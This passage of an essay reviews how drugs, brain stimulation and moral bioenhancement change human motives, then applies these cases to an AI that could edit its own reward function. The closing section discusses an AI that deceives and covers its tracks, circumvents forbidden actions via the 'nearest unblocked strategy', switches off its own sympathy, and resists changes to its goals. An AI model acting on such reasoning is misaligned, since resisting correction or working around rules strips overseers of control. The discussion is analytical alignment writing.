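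A better test would be to ask the person in both states, once he has experienced both. A change that he approves of with and without the current has a stronger claim than one he approves of only with it. The Dutchman came close to passing this test, since he had already lived with the mania and still chose to return to it. But he chose it because he wanted to move, and he accepted the mania as a side effect. In Frankfurt's terms, he did not necessarily want to have the desires that the mania gave him.

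Even if a patient approved of the change in both states, it could still be bad for other people. The Dutchman's debts may well have affected his family, and he could not consent on their behalf. To learn whether a patient still cares about others, doctors also need to ask the people who live with him.

### How common are changes in personality?

In 2018, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists had exaggerated how often deep brain stimulation changes personality, because much of their discussion relied on a small number of reports. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a reply to Gilbert, emphasises that Parkinson's disease itself often changes mood, judgement and personality. A patient who becomes irritable a year after surgery might have become irritable anyway.

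Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point to the lack of randomised trials, which could separate the effects of the disease from those of the surgery. The dispute may also be partly about what "personality" means, since *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of its psychological and ethical effects, notes that psychologists don't agree on a definition.

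The available studies suggest modest changes. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, 40 patients answered questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Their relatives reported that they had become less inclined to think before acting. Patients' own ratings fell significantly for persistence and for self-transcendence, which covers spirituality and feeling part of something larger. Their ratings of cooperativeness, which includes empathy and helpfulness, did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but the study was small and the follow-up short.

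*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, a 2025 study, asked 32 participants about the effects of brain stimulation or of a pump that delivers levodopa. Both patients and relatives described lower conscientiousness and more negative emotion in the patients. Participants judged these changes from memory, which may have affected their answers.

Other evidence suggests that stimulation can reduce impulsive behaviour. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that in most studies patients had fewer compulsions after surgery. Patients can often take less dopamine medication after surgery, which may explain the improvement. Mania like the Dutchman's seems to be unusual. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* gives an estimate of 4% for hypomania, a milder form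 of mania, after stimulation of the same brain region.

Interviews provide the most direct evidence about concern for others. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives said the patient had become more selfish, impatient or withdrawn, while one relative described a man who had become so sensitive that he cried at films. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of interview studies, reports that for some families stimulation restored the person they had known before the illness. Interviews can't show how common each outcome is.

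### Antidepressants and emotional blunting

The most widely used antidepressants are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which increase the amount of serotonin available to brain cells. Many patients say these drugs dull their emotions, including pleasant ones, an effect known as emotional blunting. Guy Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 669 patients on antidepressants in 2017, and 46% reported some blunting.

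In 2014, John Read and colleagues published an earlier survey of 1,829 New Zealanders who had taken antidepressants. 60% reported feeling emotionally numb and 39% said they cared less about others. This is one of the few direct measures of concern for others in research on medicines, but the evidence is weak. People who were unhappy with their drug may have been more likely to answer, and the survey had no comparison group. Depression can also make people numb and withdrawn, so some respondents may have been describing their illness.

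Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, studied people who were not depressed. For an average of 26 days, 32 volunteers took 20 mg of the SSRI escitalopram and 34 took a placebo. In one task, they had to learn from feedback which option was usually correct, then relearn when this changed. In another, they made a sequence of choices to win rewards.

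Langley's group fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices in the first task. A simplified version for two options, A and B, looks like this:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here β is reinforcement sensitivity, or how strongly past rewards and punishments guide the next choice. Suppose someone has learned that option A is worth 0.4 more than option B. If β is 5, she chooses A about 88% of the time, and if β is 3, about 77%. If β is 0, she chooses at random.

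The escitalopram group had lower reinforcement sensitivity in the first task, and in the second they were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. Their learning rates in the first task were no different, so they apparently learned from outcomes as usual but acted on them less. The model can't show whether rewards mattered less to them or they chose more randomly. The finding of lower reinforcement sensitivity also depends on the model, because ordinary scores on the first task, such as the number of errors, showed no clear difference.

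In a later brain-imaging study of 64 healthy volunteers, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, the drug reduced learning from punishment. Langley and colleagues suggest that reduced sensitivity to reward and punishment may explain why patients feel emotionally blunted. The drug could relieve depression by making bad news less painful, just as it makes good news less pleasant.

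The 2023 trial also included a moral judgement task and the Ultimatum Game, in which two players must agree on how to divide some money. Escitalopram had no significant effect on either, although single doses of similar drugs had affected moral judgement in earlier experiments. These tasks measure reactions to wrongdoing and unfairness more than willingness to help. They also don't show what patients mean when they say they care less, since someone may still divide money fairly but no longer feel much when her sister calls in tears.

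### Drugs that weaken an appetite

Some patients take a drug in order to want something less. Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors, which are involved in the pleasure of drinking, and has a modest benefit in alcohol dependence. A 2023 review by McPheeters and colleagues estimated that about 11 people need to take it for one more to avoid returning to heavy drinking. According to Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues, it also reduced the severity of compulsions such as gambling more than a placebo did in a trial of Parkinson's patients. This suggests that naltrexone affects something drinking and gambling have in common.

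Friendship may depend on the same system. Tristen Inagaki and colleagues reported in 2016 that 31 healthy volunteers felt less connected to other people while taking naltrexone than while taking a placebo, both in daily life and when reading affectionate messages from friends and family. This suggests that a drug used to treat drinking problems can slightly dull people's warmth towards those they love. But the study lasted only days and measured feelings, so it doesn't show that people on naltrexone become less helpful.

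Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, is prescribed for diabetes and obesity and imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Some patients taking it noticed that they also wanted less alcohol. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 48 people who drank heavily and were not seeking treatment. For nine weeks, half received low doses of semaglutide and half received a placebo.

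After eight weeks, researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by delaying drinking for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as much as they liked, up to a safe limit. Those on semaglutide drank less. The effect was medium to large, but only 25 people provided full data. In daily life, the semaglutide group reported less craving and fewer drinks on drinking days, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group. They also lost 5% of their weight, and the six smokers among them cut down on cigarettes more than the seven smokers in the placebo group.

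There is still little evidence on GLP-1 drugs for alcohol dependence. In May 2026, *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reported that only three randomised trials had been published. The first, with 127 patients, tested exenatide. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, another 2026 review, reports that exenatide weakened the response of the brain's reward areas to pictures of alcohol. The reduction in heavy drinking was clearest in obese patients.

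A drug that weakens the desire for food, alcohol and cigarettes might also reduce pleasure in music, sex or company, and some users say that semaglutide has. A large general loss of pleasure seems unlikely in most people, however. Depression scores did not change in Hendershot's trial, which used a questionnaire that included a question about whether people had enjoyed life. In 2024, Thomas Wadden and colleagues pooled trials of the higher dose that doctors use for obesity, with more than 3,000 participants, and found that depression scores were no worse on semaglutide than on placebo. These trials excluded people with serious psychiatric illness, and a questionnaire about depression could miss a small loss of pleasure.

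Hendershot's trial did not measure concern for others. People who drink less may well treat their families better, whatever the drug does to their feelings. A trial that found them kinder would therefore need to separate the effect of drinking less from any direct effect of the drug on how much they cared.

### Why the effects spread

Desires for food, money, sex and alcohol seem to depend partly on shared brain signals about what is worth pursuing, so a drug that alters those signals can change desires it was not meant to affect. Weintraub's survey allows a rough test of this. Given how common each of the four compulsions was, about 1.2% of patients would have had two or more if the compulsions occurred independently, but 3.9% did. The compulsions may cluster because the drug affects a shared signal, because some patients are more vulnerable to all of them, or both.

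Even so, most of the affected patients had only one compulsion. So changing a general signal can have specific effects, which depend on a person's habits, sex, family history and opportunities. This makes it hard to predict the effect on concern for others, which may rely on some of the same signals and also on distress at other people's pain.

A medicine could dull concern for others, so that a friend's illness no longer moves the patient. It could also leave that concern intact but create a stronger desire, such as an urge to gamble. The two effects are easy to confuse because either patient might fail to visit the friend. But the gambler would probably feel guilty and want his old priorities back, while the patient whose concern was dulled might not mind enough to mention it to a doctor.

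## Should people be made more moral by drugs?

The medicines in the last section changed people's motives by accident. Since 2008, some philosophers have argued that doctors should one day deliberately make people morally better with drugs or other biological means, which they call moral bioenhancement. Opponents fear it would threaten human freedom, or doubt that anyone can say what "better" means. Nobody has a drug that reliably makes people care more about others. The hormone oxytocin, once the leading candidate, failed a large test, and the antidepressant citalopram seems to make people more reluctant to cause pain, to themselves as much as to strangers.

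### Weakening the motives that get in the way

In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas defines moral enhancement as changing oneself in a way that can reasonably be expected to produce better motives, taken together, than one would otherwise have had. The definition covers any method, so a compassion course would qualify if there were good reason to expect it to work. Douglas points out that better motives usually benefit other people, so moral enhancement largely avoids a complaint critics often make about enhancement, that it benefits one person at the expense of others, as when a student takes a drug to become cleverer and may then beat other people to a job.

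Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, with some favouring sympathy and others correct reasoning. The best motive may also depend on a person's role, since a parent needs love and a judge needs legal reasoning. More sympathy would improve a cold person, but not someone who already feels overwhelmed by it. Douglas avoids these disputes by looking for what he calls "counter-moral emotions", which interfere with every sort of good motive. His examples are a strong aversion to a racial group and an impulse towards violence. A manager with a racial aversion will find it harder to sympathise with some job applicants and to compare their merits fairly. Weakening the aversion should therefore improve him whichever view of good motives is right.

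Douglas then imagines a man, Smith, who can take a pill that weakens an emotion of this kind. The pill has no other effects, and Smith takes it freely and for the best of reasons. Douglas finds no convincing objection to his taking it. The pill may be unnatural, but so is most medicine. The American philosopher Michael Sandel thinks people who enhance themselves are too unwilling to accept what nature has given them, but Douglas replies that nobody should accept his own bad motives. Smith may also lose part of his character, but that part may not be worth keeping.

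Another worry is that selfish people will exploit anyone whose motives improve. Douglas tests this with two people who fish in the same bay and agree to limit their catch. Neither can see what the other catches, but each knows the other's character. The table shows the payoffs for two selfish men, Jim and Sam, who always choose whatever benefits them more.

| Selfish man | His partner | Payoff for keeping to the limit | Payoff for overfishing | What he does |
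|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim | Keeps to the limit | 10 | 11 | Overfishes |
| Jim | Overfishes | 5 | 1 | Keeps to the limit |
| Sam | Keeps to the limit | 10 | 9 | Keeps to the limit |
| Sam | Overfishes | 1 | 5 | Overfishes |

Jim takes advantage of a good partner, while Sam, who values future fish stocks differently, behaves better with one. Since a good partner can make someone behave either better or worse, Douglas sees little reason to expect more exploitation overall.

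He concludes only that Smith may take the pill. Even that conclusion depends heavily on the pill having no other effects, and all the medicines in the last section have some. Naltrexone, for example, helps some people drink less but may slightly dull their warmth towards friends.

### Old instincts and modern weapons

Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, two philosophers who have written about the subject together for years, think the matter is much more urgent. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, an essay drawn from their book of the same name, argue roughly as follows:

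1. Human morality evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people, whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings.
2. People therefore care mainly about their family, their friends and the near future, and feel little responsibility for harm that they cause jointly with many others.
3. Technology now allows people to harm strangers and future generations on an enormous scale, through climate change or war.
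4. Moral education has had only modest success over more than two thousand years.
5. Researchers should therefore look for biological ways to strengthen moral motivation, for use alongside education.

The argument also assumes that it is easier to do harm than good. The British bioethicist John Harris (not the Harris who wrote about Śāntideva) disputes this in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner in 2009 and probably saved everyone on board. Persson and Savulescu reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that few people ever get such a chance, whereas almost any driver could kill several pedestrians today. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if a single card is removed. They seem to be right that, for most people on most days, harm is easier to do.

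Savulescu and Persson also doubt that democracy can solve the problem. Majority voting can't correct a bias that most voters share. Optimists sometimes cite the jury theorem, which shows that a large group usually makes the right decision by majority vote if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the right policy requires sacrifices for strangers, and each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Both figures assume that voters make their mistakes independently, which real voters don't, so neither describes an actual election.

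The step from this diagnosis to biological treatment is harder to defend, because better institutions can also make up for limited sympathy. A reader's comment on Andersson's blog post *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* (2014) gives the example of smallpox. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before countries cooperated to eradicate it, which they did without first having to change human nature.

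Climate change results from small contributions by billions of people, so a modest rise in average concern for others might help. But one person with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, and making everyone else kinder would not stop him. That risk helps to explain why Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone ever develops a safe and effective kind. They admit that such techniques are "not imminent".

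### Oxytocin

Oxytocin helps to trigger labour and breastfeeding, and contributes to bonding in many mammals. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues tested whether it also made men more trusting. Each man could send money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger then decided how much to send back. Of the 29 men who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. Oxytocin did not make the strangers return more, so the result was evidence of greater trust but not greater generosity, and a more trusting person may simply be easier to cheat.

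Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin's effects might depend on who benefits. In experiments published in 2010, they divided men into small groups that competed for money. Men on oxytocin gave more to their own group, but did not spend more on harming the rival group unless they had reason to fear it. In further experiments in 2011, Dutch men on oxytocin favoured people with Dutch names over people with Arab or German ones. If these results are right, oxytocin strengthens the bias towards one's own group that Savulescu and Persson want to overcome.

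However, these effects may not be real. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the trust experiment with 677 people, after registering their plans in advance, and found that oxytocin did not increase trust. Their team included Ernst Fehr, who had worked on the original. The evidence on group bias is also inconsistent. In 2012, Salomon Israel and colleagues reported that oxytocin made men cooperate more with the rival group as well as their own. When Anthony Lane and colleagues pooled all the oxytocin experiments from their laboratory, including those that journals had rejected, the average effect was close to zero.

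### Citalopram and levodopa

In 2010, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of the SSRI antidepressant citalopram. The volunteers became more likely to say it was wrong to harm one person directly to save several others. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game.

In 2015, Crockett's group measured how much money people would give up to prevent painful electric shocks. Each volunteer chose between options such as seven shocks for £10 or ten shocks for £15. The volunteer always kept the money, but in half the choices an anonymous stranger received the shocks instead of the volunteer. In one experiment, 89 people took either citalopram or a placebo, and in another, 86 people took either the Parkinson's medicine levodopa or a placebo. The table shows roughly how much people would give up to prevent one shock, using figures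 that University College London released at the time.

| Group | To spare oneself a shock | To spare a stranger a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |
| Levodopa | 35p | 35p |

People on the placebo gave up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare themselves. Citalopram raised both amounts by about 70%, so they still gave up roughly a quarter more for the stranger. This suggests that citalopram made people more averse to pain in general, without giving other people's pain more weight relative to their own. It could also have made money matter less to them, since Langley's volunteers acted less on rewards after several weeks on a similar drug.

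Levodopa removed the extra weight that people gave to the stranger's pain, making them more selfish. Of the two drugs, it more clearly changed how people balanced their own interests against someone else's. But the healthy volunteers took only one dose, and patients whose brains are short of dopamine may respond differently.

The effect of a dose of citalopram on a laboratory task is also poor evidence of what the drug does to people who take it for years. In Langley's longer trial, the closely related drug escitalopram had no significant effect on moral judgement. Crockett herself warned in a 2014 commentary on moral bioenhancement that serotonin affects sleep, appetite and sexual behaviour, among other things, so a drug that acts on it is unlikely to change only morality.

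Propranolol, a common heart medicine, may be the closest thing to Smith's pill. In 2012, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues, including Savulescu, gave 36 white volunteers either propranolol or a placebo. On a test that uses reaction times to measure automatic associations, the placebo group showed bias against black people and the propranolol group did not. The two groups did not differ in the attitudes they reported. The researchers did not test whether people on the drug treated anyone more fairly.

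### The freedom to do wrong

Harris thinks that even if a suitable drug existed, it might take away people's freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks people who cannot do wrong are not choosing to do right, so they deserve no credit for it. He would rather improve people through upbringing, education and better reasoning.

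Persson and Savulescu reply that this objection fails on either of the main views of free will. On one view, a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully determine it. A drug could then make someone act well more often without making her less free, just as a good upbringing could. On the other view, a choice is free only if nothing fully determines it, so no drug could fully determine a free person's choices. They add that a very good person may be psychologically unable to do something cruel, and nobody thinks this makes her a robot. Douglas argues that Smith may even become freer, because an impulse he does not endorse will no longer distort his judgement.

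This is a good defence of drugs that change how strongly people feel, but it doesn't cover a device that takes a choice away. Persson and Savulescu imagined such a device, the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it instantly makes him change his mind or forget the idea, without his noticing. It leaves lesser wrongs alone, so people can still steal a bicycle or cheat on their taxes.

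Harris finds the machine horrific because it would prevent people from learning from moral mistakes, and he compares living under it to slavery. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answer that people could still learn from smaller wrongs, and that nobody's moral education is worth the torture of a child. Harris also compares a person under such a mechanism to a man in a room he does not know is locked, who is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that if the man stays because he likes it there, he still stays freely. Likewise, the machine never interferes with a person who never thinks of murder, and she makes all her decisions for her own reasons. When Harris asks who would control the machine, they suggest that an elected assembly could review it, though the machine would stop the members from permitting murder or torture.

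That last suggestion requires everyone to trust whoever wrote the original list, with no way to correct a serious mistake in it. Others have argued more generally about trading freedom for safety. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments on both sides, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's warning against exaggerating the value of freedom, because moral behaviour matters too. It also quotes Bronstein, who doubts that moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy.

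The God Machine, however, has little to do with concern for others. A would-be murderer who forgets his plan cares no more about his victim than before. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that people who lose only the freedom to act on immoral motives may keep those motives, and so would not be morally enhanced on Douglas's definition. Persson and Savulescu also accept that such a mechanism is not moral enhancement in their sense. In a later reply, *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything can be a moral enhancement if it prevents people from choosing to try to be good.

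### Who decides what counts as better?

Crockett's 2010 experiment shows how hard it is to agree on what counts as a moral improvement. Volunteers on citalopram were more likely to say it was wrong to push one man in front of a runaway train to save five people. Someone who thinks certain acts are always forbidden may call that an improvement, while a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, may say the drug made the volunteers worse.

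Harris and Sarah Chan took the result as a reason to doubt that serotonin improves morality. *Normal Human Variation* replies that if raising serotonin makes people's moral judgements worse, lowering it should make them better, so the objection supports a different intervention. This reply is clever but hasty, because people might judge best at roughly their present serotonin level, and a drug that lowered it might do other damage.

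Douglas focused on counter-moral emotions to avoid this kind of dispute, but Harris doubts that this works. He argues that racial aversion, unlike a gut reaction such as a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but think that xenophobic feelings can persist after someone stops believing racist claims. The propranolol result fits their view, since an automatic bias changed while stated attitudes did not, but it comes from one small experiment.

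Harris also worries that a drug could weaken good emotions along with bad ones. For example, anger at someone who has tortured a friend is a strong aversion, but a moral one. In Hafenbrack's experiments, a breathing exercise that relieved guilt also made people less inclined to make amends, which is a modest example of the same problem. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, says that Harris's objections show only that this sort of enhancement is sometimes wrong, but concedes that the risk of moral decline might develop into a more serious objection. A drug may well make some people morally worse even if it improves others, because the right amount of anger or guilt depends on what has happened.

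### People who need it and won't take it

A drug that makes people kinder would be most useful to those who care least about others, but they have the least reason to want it. People who consider themselves decent may not want it either. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin published four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to change traits they saw as fundamental to who they are than traits such as memory. Kindness and empathy were among the traits they were least willing to improve.

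Moral disapproval did not explain this reluctance. People's views on whether an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. When an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really are, rather than as enhancing them, they became as interested in changing fundamental traits as in changing others. The reluctance may therefore be weaker than it looks, though these were answers about imaginary pills. People also care about the method. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, found that Americans were more troubled by using a pill to teach empathy to a bullying child than by using a video game.

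Another reader of Andersson's post suggested that the job market could solve the problem. If hospitals, banks and police forces preferred enhanced applicants, ambitious people would take the drug whether or not they wanted to be good. A third replied that employers might pay for loyalty instead, and a government might pay for ideological conformity. An employee whose drug made her more loyal would be less likely to report her firm for dumping waste in a river.

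Andersson objects that flawed people would have to design and run any such programme. If they are good enough to do it well, he argues, the programme is unnecessary. Savulescu and Persson acknowledge the difficulty and call it the bootstrapping problem. But parents and teachers are flawed too, and they still manage to teach children not to hit each other. Andersson's argument therefore doesn't prove that enhancement can't work. It is better as a warning about irreversible programmes, because a bad lesson is easier to correct than a drug given to a whole population.

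### Compulsory and secret

Parker Crutchfield, a philosopher at Western Michigan University's medical school, accepts that many people would refuse moral enhancement. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, he argues that if it ought to be compulsory, governments should keep it secret. He assumes that a safe and effective drug exists and that only its use can prevent a global catastrophe, though he accepts that no such drug currently exists.

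Crutchfield treats moral enhancement as a public health measure, like quarantine or adding fluoride to water, so he compares an open programme with a secret one by the values that guide public health. He imagines doctors giving children the drug with their vaccinations, without telling the parents or recording it. More people would receive the drug if nobody knew to refuse it, and nobody would suffer from knowing that the state had overruled their wishes. He thinks a secret programme is also better for liberty, equality and fairness, but concedes that an open one is better for transparency and public trust.

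Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, objects that the size of each benefit matters. Only about 3% of people in the UK refused a Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021. Disguising it as a flu vaccine might have reached them, but would have greatly damaged trust if anyone had found out. Austin-Eames adds that many people might be pleased to know they were becoming better parents and friends, and that people can dissent from a programme only if they know about it. Alexander Zambrano, in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, doubts that compulsory enhancement is a public health matter.

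Secrecy would also make side effects harder to discover. Relatives of Parkinson's patients often noticed compulsions that the patients did not report, but a family that did not know about a drug would be unlikely to connect it with a son's gambling.

Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement is compulsory, it should also be secret. He notes that readers who can't accept secrecy may conclude that enhancement should be voluntary, or that nobody should attempt it. His argument is more convincing as a reason to reject compulsion than as a reason to accept secrecy. But in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he argues unconditionally that governments should make moral enhancement both compulsory and secret.

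### Drugs as an aid to chosen change

In a 2018 paper on psychedelics, the philosopher Brian Earp proposed a much less ambitious aim. He argued that researchers should ask whether a drug, combined with reflection and guidance, can help someone who is already trying to become better, instead of looking for a pill that directly makes people good. For example, a man who keeps losing his temper with his children might take psilocybin with a therapist who knows what he wants to change and helps him keep working on it afterwards.

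This would answer the objection in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that people who take a drug to change their emotions, even willingly, are "passive recipients" of the change. The father still has to decide what he has done wrong and how to put it right. His case also falls between the two in a thought experiment from *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, in which Alison spends years working on her character and Beth takes a pill that gives her the same virtues at once. Alison's achievement seems greater, though their families would have no reason to prefer one woman to the other. No real drug works like Beth's pill, so anyone who wants these virtues will need to do at least some of the work that Alison did.

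Earp's proposal also fits the evidence on psychedelics better than the idea of a morality pill does, because the drugs' effects seem to vary with people's surroundings and intentions. But a guide can push a person towards the guide's values instead of helping him towards his own. Scientific American's *What if a Pill Can Change Your Politics or Religious Beliefs?* asks whether a neutral state may pay for a treatment that shifts patients' values in one direction. This worry now seems stronger for religion than for politics, because Simonsson's 2026 results showed no consistent change in authoritarian attitudes, whereas Timmermann's group found that people moved away from materialism.

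*Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* sets out a plan for a scoping review, a survey of published work, on the ethical arguments for and against using psychedelics to make people more moral. So far, the King's College London trial and others like it have relied mostly on what volunteers say about their own values. A fair test of Earp's idea would recruit people who want to treat someone better, give all of them the same guidance, and vary only the dose.

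Even if voluntary treatment worked, it would not reduce the danger that worries Persson and Savulescu most. A person who asks for help to become kinder already has some concern for others, and a person who wants to release a deadly virus will not seek treatment. Voluntary treatment might make some families happier, but preventing a catastrophe would still require laws, inspections and control over dangerous materials.

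## What do the human cases tell us about an AI that can change its own motivations?

No drug reliably makes people kinder, but an AI that could edit its own program might be able to change its motivations directly, by changing what it finds rewarding or retraining itself on examples of what it wanted to become. The human cases suggest that it might misjudge the results, because people rarely foresee how changing one desire will affect the others. They are weaker evidence about whether its concern for others would survive, because no human method removes the capacity for sympathy itself, and an AI might be able to do that.

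### A reward function with sympathy in it

Byrnes considers a human-like AI, which he calls "brain-like AGI", that would learn in broadly the way the brain does and would differ a good deal from the language models behind today's chatbots. In his view, human genes supply a reward function, which makes eating when hungry feel good, for example. People then learn more specific desires from experience, such as a fondness for one café. The source code of a brain-like AGI would have a place for a reward function, and its programmers could write anything there. Byrnes thinks the choice of reward function is the most important decision in making such an AI safe.

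*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a hypothetical in which researchers have already built an AI that pursues its rewards with complete indifference to people, lies when lying helps, and covers its tracks. The researchers ask what reward function to use instead, and the paper suggests adapting two human drives.

Byrnes calls one of these drives Sympathy Reward, which makes a person feel good when she thinks a friend is happy and bad when she thinks the friend is suffering. The other, Approval Reward, works the same way when the friend is thinking about *her*, so she wants people to like her and give her credit for helping. She can also imagine how people she admires would see her, so she may take pride in being honest even when nobody is watching. Byrnes would leave out spite and the urge to pick fights, which he thinks are the same drives reversed for enemies.

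Byrnes wants both sympathy and Approval Reward because sympathy alone could be disastrous. An AI that cared only about how people felt might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them. Approval Reward should add respect for what people want and for social norms. Byrnes argues that there must be some strength of sympathy that is useful without overwhelming everything else, but he does not know what it is.

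### What kind of edit each human method resembles

People have no access to their reward function, so they change their motives indirectly. The table gives a rough AI equivalent for each of the main methods.

| Human method | What it seems to change | Similar edit in an AI | Effect on concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditation | Learned habits of attention and self-image | Retraining learned desires but keeping the reward function | Slightly more helping on average, mostly soon after a session |
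| Dopamine agonists | The strength of a signal that many desires share | Turning one general setting up or down | Rarely measured, though some families suffered |
| Asceticism | Whether a person satisfies a drive | Blocking an action but still rewarding it | Varies with severity, length and company |
| Psychedelics | How firmly a person holds beliefs, for a few hours | Learning much faster for a short time | More empathy for a few hours, uncertain afterwards |

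Asceticism is the least promising model. The starving men in Minnesota thought about food more as they ate less, so refusing to satisfy a drive did not remove it. Byrnes discusses a related problem in AI, the "nearest unblocked strategy". If designers forbid one way of reaching a goal, a capable system will look for the most similar way that they forgot to forbid. An AI that blocked its own actions without changing the reward behind them could work around its own rule.

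Some patients who took dopamine drugs to help them move began to gamble. Similarly, an AI that raised its general sensitivity to reward so that it could finish tasks faster might also strengthen desires that had nothing to do with those tasks.

None of these methods deletes sympathy. Antidepressants may come closest, since some patients say they care less about others, but the drugs dull many feelings at once and presumably leave the innate drive in place. We can only infer what would happen without the drive, using the learning rule that explained the effect of dopamine drugs as a rough guide.

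Suppose an AI has learned to value helping a friend at 10, because its sympathy gives it a reward of 10 each time. Helping takes effort worth 2. The AI then deletes its sympathy, so helping brings no reward, and each unrewarded act lowers its estimate by a tenth, to 9, then 8.1. It will help 16 more times before the estimate falls below 2 and it stops. Anyone who tested it on the day of the edit would find it as helpful as before.

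Real learning is more complicated, and pride in being helpful might keep the AI helpful for longer. But the example suggests why human kindness may last better than an edited AI's. Someone whose concern for her neighbours has faded still has the drive that taught her to care, and a crying child may revive her concern. This may be part of why the parents in Martin's study who had lost their ordinary emotions still collected their children from school. Their reliability is weak evidence about how an AI would behave after removing that drive.

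### Would an AI that cares refuse to stop caring?

There is a well-known argument that such an AI would never delete its sympathy. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would resist, because by its present standards a future of burning books is terrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses Gandhi as his example. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. In general terms:

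1. An agent judges its options by the goals it has now.
2. If it changes its goals, its future self will pursue the new ones.
3. Judged by its present goals, that future will usually be worse.
4. So it will refuse to change them.

Riis's surveys about drugs suggested that people protect their kindness to some extent. But the human cases also include several ways people's motives change without anyone refusing.

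People can change their motivations without realising it. A Parkinson's patient may take a drug to walk more easily, unaware that it can cause compulsive gambling. An AI may have an advantage because it could edit a copy of itself and watch how the copy behaved. But Corvol's long follow-up of patients found far more compulsions than one-time surveys had, so a short test would probably miss many side effects.

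Change can also come in steps that each look harmless. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might accept the first, since he could do a lot of good with the money. But he would then be slightly less opposed to murder when he considered the next pill. If each pill removes 1% of the remaining reluctance, half the original reluctance is gone after 69 pills. Alexander advises Gandhi to set a limit beforehand and arrange a penalty for passing it.

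People also change by learning, which doesn't feel like editing themselves. Byrnes thinks that careful philosophical thinking could by itself change an AI's picture of the world so much that its old values no longer clearly applied. Even an AI that guarded its goals would have no obvious reason to avoid such thinking.

Some people want their values to change. The real Gandhi would surely have refused the pill, but he also tried for decades to stop preferring his family and friends to strangers. An ordinary father would consider this a loss, and Gandhi's eldest son seems to have felt it. So even if a caring AI refuses to stop caring, it may still choose to care about different people.

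Sympathy also hurts, so people have a reason to get rid of it. Byrnes points out that people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut him out, and tend to choose whichever feels better. A woman who crosses the road to avoid a beggar wants to stop feeling bad, though she does not want him to starve. An AI with access to its own reward function could switch off its sympathy permanently. Whether it would do so depends on what its learned desires are about. An AI that wants the beggar to eat has a reason to keep its sympathy, because losing it could make it stop helping him, but one that mainly wants relief from its own discomfort has a reason to switch it off. Psychologists' distinction between empathic concern and empathic distress may therefore matter a great deal to anyone who tries to build sympathy into a machine.

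Omohundro's argument is most convincing when an agent knows it is about to change its goals, can foresee the result and cares about something beyond its own feelings. Few of the people described so far met all three conditions.

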